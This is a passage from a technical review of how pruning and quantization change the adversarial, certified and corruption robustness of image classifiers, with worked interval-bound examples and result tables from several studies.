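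PTQ avoids this danger because it does not retrain the weights. At 4 and 8 bits, it kept the original robustness, and adversarial QAT improved on it by less than one point. Neither worked at 2 bits, where the networks failed to converge.

Li and colleagues write that robustness under PTQ falls as bit width decreases, but their own scores rise slightly, from 46.43% at 32 bits to 47.84% at 4 bits. Differences this small may disappear under a stronger attack. The 50.29% score for the 4-bit network that started from ordinary weights is especially doubtful because it is 13 points above the 8-bit version's, even though the 4-bit network has lower clean accuracy. Testing with PGD alone also cannot rule out gradient masking.

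Guesmi and colleagues found a larger advantage for QAT. Under 20-step PGD at 0.03, their adversarially trained networks scored 74.53% in full precision, 68.6% with QAT and 62.85% with PTQ. Clean accuracy fell by similar amounts, from 78.25% in full precision to 71.83% with QAT and 65.29% with PTQ, so each network kept 95% to 96% of its clean accuracy under attack. Rounding appears to have hurt overall classification more than it hurt robustness specifically. The earlier doubts about the strength of their PGD attack also apply to these results.

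Tests with AutoAttack are rarer. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) used AutoAttack's two versions of adaptive PGD but not FAB or Square Attack. They rounded ordinarily trained networks to 8 bits, then adversarially trained them for only three epochs. On SVHN, a wide ResNet treated this way had 38.76% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255, compared with 38.37% for a full-precision network adversarially trained throughout. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 20.77% and 19.99%, respectively.

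The short procedure matched full adversarial training, but that baseline is very weak on CIFAR-10. All the full-precision networks trained for just 20 epochs. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, 2025) reports 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a full-precision network at the same perturbation budget. The experiment shows that 8-bit rounding need not reduce the robustness of a weakly robust network, but strongly robust networks may lose more.

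For 8-bit networks, Thorsteinsson and colleagues found no benefit from QAT either. Their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 57.23% robust accuracy with PTQ followed by adversarial fine-tuning and 55.38% with QAT. At 4 bits, QAT better preserved the ResNet-18's clean and robust accuracy, but it failed in a small eight-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

### The cost in time and data

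Adversarial QAT with seven PGD steps requires eight gradient computations per update instead of one. Starting from a trained network reduces the number of updates. On CIFAR-10, Thorsteinsson and colleagues needed about 118 minutes for full adversarial training, 14 for adversarially fine-tuning the uncompressed network and 10 for fine-tuning a compressed one. Fine-tuning saves less time if the developer must first train the ordinary network.

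Li and colleagues trained quantized networks to match a robust full-precision teacher, which requires no new adversarial examples. When the 8-bit network started from the teacher's weights, it reached 48.16% accuracy under PGD attack with all the training images and 45.65% with 500 of them (1%). At 4 bits, the scores were 45.10% and 43.42%, but using only 500 images also lowered clean accuracy from 74.40% to 66.89%. Starting weights mattered far more than the amount of data, since an 8-bit network that started from ordinary weights reached only 18.52% under PGD even with all the images.

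Adversarial training, which makes the full-precision network robust, may use 20 to 100 times as many images as the original dataset contains, according to *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024). For CIFAR-10, that would be one to five million images. Wu also used images from a generative model. Because PTQ and teacher-based training can reuse the finished weights, a developer may need this much data only once, to train the full-precision network. Li and colleagues tested this approach with a teacher whose robust accuracy was 46.43%, far below that of the best full-precision networks.

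## Provable robustness of pruned and quantized networks

Accuracy under attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, while certification gives a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget alters the predicted class of a given image, so it holds against every attack within that budget. Gradient masking can stop an attack from finding errors, but it cannot make an incorrect proof valid.

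Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier can prove that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. If a network has 60% accuracy under attack and 40% certified accuracy, its true robust accuracy is between those figures. Low certified accuracy can mean that the network is fragile or only that it is hard to analyse, and compression can change both its robustness and how hard it is to analyse.

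### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to find a certificate is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, whatever the attacker does within the budget. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and radii r, the outputs have

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where b holds the offsets and |W| the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero.

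Take a network with inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, each of which an attacker can change by up to 0.1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The correct class leads the other by a margin of h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. The calculation has three steps:

1. The inputs run from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. The sum has midpoint 1.0 and the difference 0.2, both with radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. So h₁ runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and h₂ from 0 to 0.4.
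3. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the highest is 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7.

The IBP bounds allow a negative margin, so they give no certificate, even though the network is robust here. Since x₁ is never below x₂, the margin equals 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. The IBP bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7.

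Deleting a weight removes a term from |W| r, so the intervals leaving that layer get narrower or stay the same. It also moves the midpoints:

| Network | Margin on the original input | True range under attack | Range from IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| Without the weight from x₁ to h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Without the weight from x₂ to h₁ | −0.1 | −0.2 to 0 | −0.4 to 0.2 |

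The first deletion makes h₂ zero for every permitted input, and the network is certified. It also changes the network's predictions elsewhere. For inputs of 0.6 and 0.1, the dense network has a margin of −0.3 and predicts the second class, while the pruned network has a margin of 0.2 and predicts the first. If the dense network was right, pruning has reduced accuracy. The second deletion also narrows the range, but it makes the network misclassify the original input.

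In deeper networks, shifting an interval's midpoint can switch on a neuron that was off, which widens the intervals in later layers. A bound that depends only on the size of the weights avoids this problem. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves that pruning alone always improves such a bound for networks trained by reinforcement learning. Further training can enlarge the remaining weights and undo the improvement.

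### Tighter bounds and complete verification

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives looser bounds in deeper networks because it does not track how each layer's inputs are related. CROWN preserves those relations by expressing bounds on the output as linear functions of the original input. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with IBP's in MNIST networks, which changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

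CROWN is still inexact for unstable neurons, those whose input interval includes both negative and positive values, because ReLU bends at zero. A complete verifier splits these neurons one at a time into an off case and an on case until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The number of cases can double with every unstable neuron, so the verifier often runs out of time. Pruning can therefore raise certified accuracy just by leaving fewer unstable neurons.

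### Certificates after pruning

Certified training minimizes an upper limit on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on PGD examples. Sehwag and colleagues combined HYDRA with two versions of it: CROWN-IBP, which is based on interval bounds, and MixTrain, which uses linear ones. They also tried randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from how often the leading class wins. That guarantee is statistical, so it holds with high probability. These are the clean and certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255:

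| Training and network | Dense | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, larger convolutional network | 58.0% / 45.5% | 59.1% / 47.0% | 57.8% / 46.2% | 47.7% / 39.4% |
| MixTrain, same network | 63.8% / 47.7% | 65.7% / 49.6% | 60.2% / 45.3% | 42.7% / 35.3% |
| Randomized smoothing, VGG-16 | 82.1% / 61.1% | 83.4% / 60.7% | 83.1% / 59.9% | 77.1% / 54.4% |

Removing 90% of the weights barely reduced certified accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. At 99% sparsity, certified accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points. Some very sparse networks failed to train. With MixTrain on SVHN, every 99% sparse network scored 19.6%, the accuracy from always guessing the most common digit.

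HYDRA's learned scores made little difference for CROWN-IBP at 90% sparsity, where magnitude pruning reached 46.9% certified accuracy, 0.1 points below HYDRA. At 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning was 4.8 points behind. HYDRA's search also found certifiable subnetworks in networks trained for other purposes. A subnetwork with half the weights of an adversarially trained VGG-16, selected with the smoothing objective and not finetuned, had 63.6% certified accuracy, more than the dense network trained for smoothing.

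Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, reran HYDRA's code with CROWN-IBP on SVHN and got the opposite ranking from the original results. At 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning scored 47.47% and HYDRA 44.14%, compared with 38.2% and 42.8% originally. In the rerun, magnitude pruning also did better at 99% sparsity than at 95%, so training noise probably accounts for a few points, and a gap of this size between the two methods is not reliable.

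Li and colleagues pruned a seven-layer convolutional network in 16 rounds, resetting the remaining weights after each round. They gave a complete verifier up to 300 seconds per image. With certified training at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, magnitude pruning to 13% of the weights raised certified accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1% and clean accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0%. These figures are averages over five training runs, but they come from only 200 test images. Li and colleagues also reported the pruning round with the best certified accuracy, so some of the seven-point gain comes from selecting that round. At 8/255, magnitude pruning gained only half a point, or one image in 200.

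They also designed a penalty against unstable neurons. For a neuron whose input ranges from l to u, they measure instability as −l · u. An interval from −2 to 2 scores 4, while an equally wide one from −0.1 to 3.9 scores 0.39. The penalty is larger for neurons in channels that batch normalization scales down, since these matter less to the output. Adding it to magnitude pruning raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 50.1% to 51.2%, a difference of about two images.

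### When certificates and attacks disagree

Li and colleagues also pruned networks after adversarial training with a version of FGSM. On all three datasets, the dense network was better under attack and the pruned one had far more certificates:

| Dataset and budget | Dense, under attack | Dense, certified | 97% sparse, under attack | 97% sparse, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 81.2% | 1.5% | 75.3% | 39.0% |
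| SVHN, 2/255 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 84.4% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.6% | 1.5% | 55.4% | 23.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the dense network's true robust accuracy could be from 1.5% to 68.6%, and the pruned network's from 23.5% to 55.4%. These ranges overlap, so the results do not establish which network is more robust. They do show that the pruned network is easier to verify. The verifier spent an average of 135 seconds per image on the pruned network and 279 seconds, close to the time limit, on the dense one.

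Pruning also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 62.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the share of unstable neurons, which generally fell as sparsity rose. If every neuron were stable, the network would be linear over the permitted inputs, making it easy to verify but limiting what it could express.

A developer who needs proofs might reasonably choose the pruned network, because a prediction that hasn't been proved robust is useless to them even if it is robust. But the rise from 1.5% to 23.5% is not evidence that pruning made the network harder to attack.

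### Rounding can break a certificate

Sehwag and colleagues found that rounding their pruned networks to 8 bits, even at 99% sparsity, reduced clean and robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Even so, rounding can invalidate a robustness certificate. Suppose a verifier proves that a full-precision network scores the correct class at least 0.02 above any other for every permitted image. If rounding can shift this margin by 0.05, some permitted image may have a negative margin. The proof carries over to the rounded network only if the guaranteed margin is larger than the greatest shift that rounding can cause.

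Using more bits does not always make a quantized network more robust, as Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* Suppose an attacker can lower a score to 0.3125 but no further, and the correct class wins if the rounded score exceeds 0.3. With one binary digit after the point, 0.3125 rounds to 0.5, with two it rounds to 0.25, and with three it rounds to 0.375 (rounding ties upwards). The network is therefore robust with one or three fractional digits and vulnerable with two.

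To verify the network that actually runs on a device, Giacobbe and colleagues translated its integer arithmetic, including the rounding, into a logical formula about bits. A solver then searches for a permitted input that gives the wrong class. If it finds one, that input is an attack, and if it proves that there is none, the image has a certificate. They tested a network with 890 neurons on MNIST, allowing changes of one or two steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. These results cover the 244 images for which every check finished:

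| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.4% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Robust accuracy, exact | 69.7% | 86.5% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Robust in full precision, not after rounding | 25.0% | 6.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | – |
| Robust after rounding, not in full precision | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | – |

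At 6 bits, a quarter of all images lost the robustness they had in full precision. Clean accuracy fell by 21 points, so most of these images appear to be misclassified even without an attack. The share of robust images never fell as bits were added, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10.

These exact results also show how many vulnerable images an attack misses, which can rarely be checked. An iterative version of FGSM found every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about a tenth of them at 7 bits. The 9-bit, 10-bit and full-precision networks were equally robust, but under the attack the 9-bit network appeared the most robust, with 92.2% accuracy compared with 91.4% for the other two. For this small network, attacks and proofs still gave almost the same ranking of precisions.

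The exact method is very slow. The median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits and nearly 9 hours at 10 bits, even after Giacobbe and colleagues rearranged the long sums to suit the solver.

### Training quantized networks for certificates

Intervals are much faster to compute, and they can account for rounding. Rounding never reverses the order of two values, so rounding both ends of an interval is enough. This can narrow or widen the interval, just as rounding can erase or enlarge a change to a single activation.

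Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, built this into training. Their loss adds up how far the upper limit of each wrong class exceeds the lower limit of the correct one, and the straight-through estimator carries the gradients past the rounding. They trained 8-bit networks with budgets that rose gradually to 4/255:

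| Dataset | Clean | Certified at 1/255 | Certified at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The best earlier results at 4/255 were 53% and 36%, from a solver-based method on smaller networks. Most of the improvement seems to come from training networks that are easy to certify. Lechner and colleagues also wrote a complete verifier that repeatedly halves the set of permitted images. In principle it always finishes, because a quantized input has finitely many values, but letting each of 784 pixels move one step up or down gives as many as 3⁷⁸⁴ images. With 20 seconds per image, the verifier left 18.51% of the Fashion-MNIST images undecided at 4/255, compared with 19.23% for plain intervals plus PGD.

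The method failed on CIFAR-10. Depending on how strongly training shrank the weights, the network had either 39.6% clean accuracy and 34.1% certified accuracy at 1/255, or 83.1% clean accuracy and no certificates at all. Larger networks gave results like the latter. Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to clipping. The ends of the intervals reached the limits of the 8-bit range even when the ordinary activations did not. Beyond those limits the gradient is zero, so training could no longer narrow the intervals. They suggest choosing the range to fit the intervals instead of the activations.

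### How large a network verifiers can handle

Certified training still relies on small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls a seven-layer convolutional network the standard choice and uses it for images no larger than 64 × 64 pixels. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) nevertheless used powerful hardware, running complete verification on machines with four Nvidia H100 processors each.

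The problems in the field's annual competition give an idea of what verifiers attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list image classifiers of these sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers with 2 or 3 layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | CIFAR-10 at 1/255 |
| Binary networks for traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 problems, budgets from 1 to 15 pixel steps |
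| ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 ImageNet problems, some changing a single pixel |

The sizes were essentially the same a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A listed problem has not necessarily been solved, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin did obtain a complete proof for a property of the larger CIFAR-100 ResNet.

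In one set of complete verification runs, most of the memory went to settings that the verifier stores for each neuron, not to the network's weights. Storing weights in fewer bits or deleting individual weights should therefore save little memory, whereas removing whole neurons or channels should help. Li and colleagues found that each additional 30% or so of channels removed cut verification time by about half in networks with certified training. Memory use also fell considerably.

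Robustness proofs for full-precision networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers also round 32-bit numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input extremely close to a decision boundary can change class depending on the details of the software that runs the network. These rounding errors are far smaller than those of 8-bit rounding, but a certificate with almost no margin may still not hold on a real device.

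## Pruned networks on corrupted and shifted images

Robustness certificates cover only small changes to an image, and fog or an unfamiliar drawing style changes it far more. Researchers disagree about how pruning affects accuracy on such images. *Selective Brain Damage* (Hooker, Courville et al., 2019) and *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal et al., 2021) found that pruned networks with good clean accuracy lose more accuracy than dense ones on these images. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson et al., 2021) attributed this loss to the pruning method and reported that other methods make a network more robust than its dense original.

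### Noise does most of the damage

Hooker and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several sparsities. They used gradual magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in steps during training. These are the average accuracies on clean images and on some of the ImageNet-C corruptions:

| Test images | Dense | 30% sparse | 70% sparse | 90% sparse | Loss at 90% (points) |
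|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 76.5% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 4 |
| Brightness | 69% | 69% | 67% | 64% | 5 |
| JPEG compression | 66% | 65% | 63% | 61% | 5 |
| Fog | 56% | 56% | 54% | 50% | 6 |
| Contrast | 42% | 42% | 41% | 38% | 4 |
| Gaussian noise | 45% | 45% | 42% | 33% | 12 |
| Shot noise | 44% | 43% | 40% | 31% | 13 |
| Impulse noise | 42% | 41% | 38% | 25% | 17 |

At 90% sparsity, pruning reduced accuracy three to four times as much on images with the three kinds of noise as on clean images. On images with other corruptions, it reduced accuracy by 4 to 6 points, hardly more than on clean images. Diffenderfer and colleagues cite these results as a drop of up to 40%, which is the relative drop under impulse noise, from 42% to 25% accuracy.

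The 90% sparse networks were also clearly worse on clean images, so they do not show what happens when clean accuracy stays the same. The 30% sparse networks came closest to keeping their clean accuracy, and they lost at most about one point on any corruption.

Hooker and colleagues also found that accuracy on ImageNet-A fell as sparsity rose. This is weaker evidence, because a dense ResNet-50's accuracy on this set is already close to zero.

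Even on clean images, pruning affects some classes much more than others. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 17 points on muzzles but rose by nearly 5 on CD players. Among the 50,000 test images, Hooker and colleagues found 5,136 on which the most frequent answer of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 dense ones. In a sample that 85 volunteers labelled, 62% of such images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 41% required telling very similar classes apart, compared with 7%. Visible defects such as blur or overlaid text were no more common among them (11%, compared with 13%). Pruning therefore seems to hurt most on ambiguous photographs and on heavy artificial noise, and these may be separate problems.

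### How much of a network is safe to remove

Liebenwein and colleagues turned the question round and asked how many weights a developer can remove before accuracy drops. They call the answer the prune potential:

P(D) = the largest sparsity at which error(pruned, D) − error(dense, D) ≤ δ

Here D is the kind of test data, and δ is 0.5 percentage points. If a network can lose 90% of its weights and stay within this margin on clean images, but only 60% on foggy ones, its prune potential is 90% for clean images and 60% for fog.

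They pruned networks in rounds, repeating the full training schedule after each. The corrupted images had the middle severity, level 3 of 5, and the last column averages over all corruptions:

| Network and training data | What they removed | Prune potential, clean | Prune potential, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 65.0% | 55.3% |
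| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| Wide ResNet-16-8, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Wide ResNet-16-8, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

The VGG-16 needs only 2% of its weights on clean images but 19% on corrupted ones. The wide ResNet also needs 2% on clean images but only 4.3% on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy could not have predicted this difference between the two networks.

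The ResNet-20's prune potential was close to zero under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, but JPEG compression hardly changed it. The prune potential can be zero even when pruning lowers accuracy only slightly. For example, it is zero if a dense network scores 70% on noisy images and every pruned version scores 69.4%.

A second measure, excess error, is the rise in a network's error rate from clean to corrupted images. If that rise is 20 points for the dense network and 22.5 for the pruned one, pruning has added 2.5 points beyond its effect on clean accuracy. For the ResNet-20, the added error reached a little over 2 points with weight pruning and 3 with filter pruning. The harm was therefore modest on average, and it varied more between runs as sparsity grew.

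Liebenwein and colleagues reversed much of this loss in prune potential by adding nine of the corruptions to the training images, both before and after pruning. Prune potential also recovered considerably on corruptions they had held out, though it stayed low for some of these. The held-out corruptions came from the same four families as the training ones (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), so they were not entirely new to the network. The researchers advise not pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur in deployment, which seems too strict for a network like the wide ResNet.

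### Six ways to prune

Diffenderfer and colleagues tested whether the pruning method matters. They pruned five architectures to five sparsities between 50% and 95% by six methods, with five runs each, for 750 pruned networks in all. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C. The methods differ mainly in what happens to the weights that remain:

| Method | When it removes weights | What the remaining weights learn |
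|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | Once, after training | They keep their trained values and adjust slightly at a low learning rate |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | In steps during one training run | They keep adapting as others disappear |
| Weight rewinding | 20% of the remainder after each full training run | They return to early values and train again |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 20% of the remainder after each full training run | They keep their trained values and repeat the training schedule, including its large early steps |
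| Edgepopup | During a search over random weights | Nothing; only the mask learns |
| Biprop | During a search over random weights | Nothing; the search also rounds each weight to one of two values |

Finetuning uses the low learning rate from the end of training, so each update is small and the weights stay close to those of the trained dense network. Both rewinding methods let the weights move much further. Edgepopup and biprop prune at initialization and never train the weights.

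Finetuning and gradual pruning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, especially at high sparsity, in line with the results of Hooker and colleagues. The two rewinding methods moderately improved both clean and corrupted accuracy. Pruning at initialization improved accuracy on corrupted images the most, even where clean accuracy was slightly below the dense network's. At high sparsity, these gains required starting with a large enough network.

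Differences in training make the pruned networks' gains over the dense networks less certain. Reaching 95% sparsity by removing 20% of the remaining weights at a time takes about 14 rounds, so a network pruned by learning-rate rewinding has gone through the training schedule about 15 times, and the dense network only once. Some of the pruned network's advantage could come from this longer training. The dense versions of the small convolutional networks also used a different optimizer and lacked the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that all the pruned versions had. Neither difference explains why finetuning did worse than rewinding.

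The choice of method does not fully resolve the conflict with Liebenwein and colleagues either, because repeating the full training schedule after each round of pruning is essentially learning-rate rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues reply that pruning did more harm in the smaller networks, as they would expect. This fits the results for the ResNet-20 and the wide ResNet, but the VGG-16 was large enough to lose 98% of its weights without much loss of accuracy on clean images, and pruning still reduced its accuracy on corrupted ones.

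Edgepopup, which prunes at initialization, also improved robustness when the random weights had full precision, so binary weights do not fully explain the gains. Ranking weights across the whole network gave better robustness at nearly every sparsity than removing the same share from every layer, although equal shares gave the best clean accuracy.

Diffenderfer and colleagues also combined pruned networks into ensembles. Half the members trained on images with added Gaussian noise and half with AugMix, which blends each training image with randomly altered copies of itself. An ensemble of six wide ResNets pruned by learning-rate rewinding reached 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with 54 megabytes of weights, compared with 92.17% for the previous best network, which took 94 megabytes. This ensemble processes test images in batches of 100 and uses only the members whose training images most resemble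 the batch. This works well in a benchmark that presents one corruption at a time, but it might work less well on a mixed stream of images.

### Testing one frequency at a time

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes such as a bright sky above dark ground. High frequencies are fine detail, including the speckle of pixel noise. CIFAR-10-C covers only some frequencies, so Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the others separately. They added a single wave pattern U to each test image X:

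X′ = X + r · ε · U

Here r is randomly +1 or −1, and ε sets the strength of the pattern. Measuring the error rate at each frequency gives a map of the network's sensitivity.

They drew such maps for an eight-layer convolutional network at 80% sparsity. Finetuning and gradual pruning raised the error rate at more frequencies than the other methods, by up to 10 points. Rewinding reduced errors mildly to moderately over much of the map. Pruning at initialization lowered the error rate at nearly all frequencies, by as much as 50 points. The corruption results therefore do not depend on the particular corruptions in the benchmark.

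### Effective robustness

Networks with higher clean accuracy usually do better on shifted images too. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies of many different networks fall close to a line. A network has effective robustness if it lies above that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy that the line predicts from clean accuracy

Suppose the line predicts 70% accuracy on shifted images for a network with 90% clean accuracy, and 62% for one with 85%. A network that scores 85% on clean images and 70% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of 8 points, even though it does no better on the shifted images than an ordinary network with 90% clean accuracy. Some researchers use the term differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), for example, defines it as shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

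In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) examined when pruning moves a network off the line. They applied the same six methods to three architectures and sorted the test sets by frequency. Brightness and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency, defocus blur and pixelation are mid-frequency, and Gaussian and impulse noise are high-frequency.

Clean accuracy was generally still a good predictor of accuracy on images with low-frequency changes, but often not on images with pixelation or noise. Among networks pruned at initialization, the relation could reverse under high-frequency corruptions, with networks that had lower clean accuracy doing better on noisy images.

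A plausible reason is that fine detail helps on clean images but is misleading on noisy ones. A network that ignores fur texture may confuse a few more cats and dogs, but speckle in the same frequency range will disturb it less. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did not establish this or any other cause. They tried several measures of how smoothly a network responds to changes in its input, including the size of its gradients with respect to the image, which rarely predicted accuracy on shifted images.

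Another measure was based on the amplitude and phase of the waves that make up an image. Amplitude is the strength of each wave, and phase is its position, which determines where edges appear. The test replaced one image's amplitudes with another's in 100 small steps and recorded when the network's prediction changed. Among networks pruned at initialization, those whose predictions changed later tended to be more robust, but the measure did not explain most of the results at high frequencies.

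### Training that is sparse throughout

Dynamic sparse training also seems to reduce a network's reliance on fine detail. Like FlyingBird, it keeps deleting and regrowing connections while the network trains. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested four such methods on corrupted images. SET regrows connections at random, while RigL regrows those with the largest gradients. MEST and GraNet start with more weights than they finish with.

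A ResNet-34 trained with SET at 50% sparsity beat its dense counterpart on 18 of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 gained mainly on noise, and the gains grew with severity. MEST improved accuracy under the strongest impulse and Gaussian noise by nearly 25% in relative terms (a rise from 10% to 12.5% would be 25%). That network was only 10% sparse, which saves little memory.

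Wu and colleagues argue that the changing connections regularize the network and steer it towards low frequencies. They claim a benefit only at sparsities of up to about 50%. This is compatible with the results of Hooker and colleagues, whose networks changed little over that range and had their large losses under noise at 90%.

### Removing filters and channels

Liebenwein and colleagues found that networks could be pruned less by removing filters than by removing single weights under every corruption they tried. *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs* (Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2021) also found larger losses on corrupted images from filter pruning than from weight pruning.

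Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, found no such difference between pruning filters and pruning weights. They pruned trained networks by up to 70%, finetuned them for 40 epochs and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Both kinds of pruning left accuracy about the same or slightly better at all five corruption severities. Channel pruning did not harm a VGG-19, but a ResNet-164 began to lose accuracy at about 60% pruning. Mitra and colleagues suggest that the information that makes a network robust to corruption is spread over many channels, so wide networks can lose more of them.

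The three methods did not remove comparable amounts, though. In the ResNet-110, filter pruning was limited to the first layer of each block in the first of three stages, about a sixth of the network's layers, and "70%" refers only to the filters in those layers. Channel pruning used one threshold for the whole network and so removed far more. The ResNet-164 may have performed worse because of the amount of pruning rather than the method.

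The finding that pruning up to 70% of weights did no harm is also consistent with the other studies. Mitra and colleagues finetuned at a low learning rate, which did badly in Diffenderfer and colleagues' tests, but the damage in those tests was greatest at higher sparsities.

### Flattening the loss before pruning

Bair, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*, introduced AdaSAP, which prepares a network so that removing channels does less harm. It relies on sharpness, the most by which the loss can rise when the weights move a small distance:

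sharpness = [ the maximum of L(w + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ ] − L(w)

In this formula, ε is a shift in the weights w, and ρ is the largest shift allowed. Deleting a neuron shifts its weights to zero. If the loss is flat around those weights, this shift should increase the loss only slightly. A corrupted image changes what each layer computes, much as a shift in the weights would, so flatness may also make the network more robust to corruption.

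The method has three steps:

1. Train the dense network so that the loss becomes flat, especially around unimportant neurons.
2. Remove the least important neurons while this training continues.
3. Train the remaining network for flatness everywhere.

"Neuron" here means a whole channel, and its importance score sᵢ is the length of its weight vector. In the first two steps, the score sets how far the training may shift the neuron's weights:

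ρᵢ = ρ_max − (sᵢ − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) · (ρ_max − ρ_min)

If scores run from 0 to 10 and shifts from 0.1 to 0.5, a neuron with a score of 2 gets a shift of 0.42 and one with a score of 9 gets 0.14. The neurons most likely to be pruned therefore get the largest shifts. The updates work as in S2AP, but they shift the weights instead of the importance scores.

Bair and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The magnitude rows show the same kind of channel pruning without the flatness training:

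| Network | Weights kept | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 77.32% | 64.79% | 42.46% |
| Magnitude | 76% | 77.32% | 65.20% | 40.73% |
| AdaSAP | 77% | 78.29% | 66.14% | 43.22% |
| Magnitude | 44% | 76.83% | 64.92% | 39.27% |
| AdaSAP | 40% | 77.27% | 64.51% | 41.23% |
| Magnitude | 20% | 73.80% | 61.40% | 35.27% |
| AdaSAP | 20% | 74.63% | 62.08% | 37.30% |

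AdaSAP added 2.0 to 2.5 points on corrupted images and less than one point on clean ones. The paper's headline gains of up to 6 points on ImageNet-C are over weaker pruning methods. With 77% of its weights left, the AdaSAP network beat the dense one, but the dense network had no flatness training, so this does not show that pruning itself helped. With 20% left, AdaSAP scored 5.2 points below the dense network on ImageNet-C.

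Most of the benefit seems to come from flatness in general. A network trained with equal shifts for all neurons and pruned to 19% of its weights scored 36.66% on ImageNet-C, compared with 37.30% for AdaSAP at the same size, though the two also used different pruning criteria. AdaSAP roughly doubles training time, from 17 to 32 hours on eight Nvidia V100 processors, because each update requires two gradient computations.

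### New photographs and new styles

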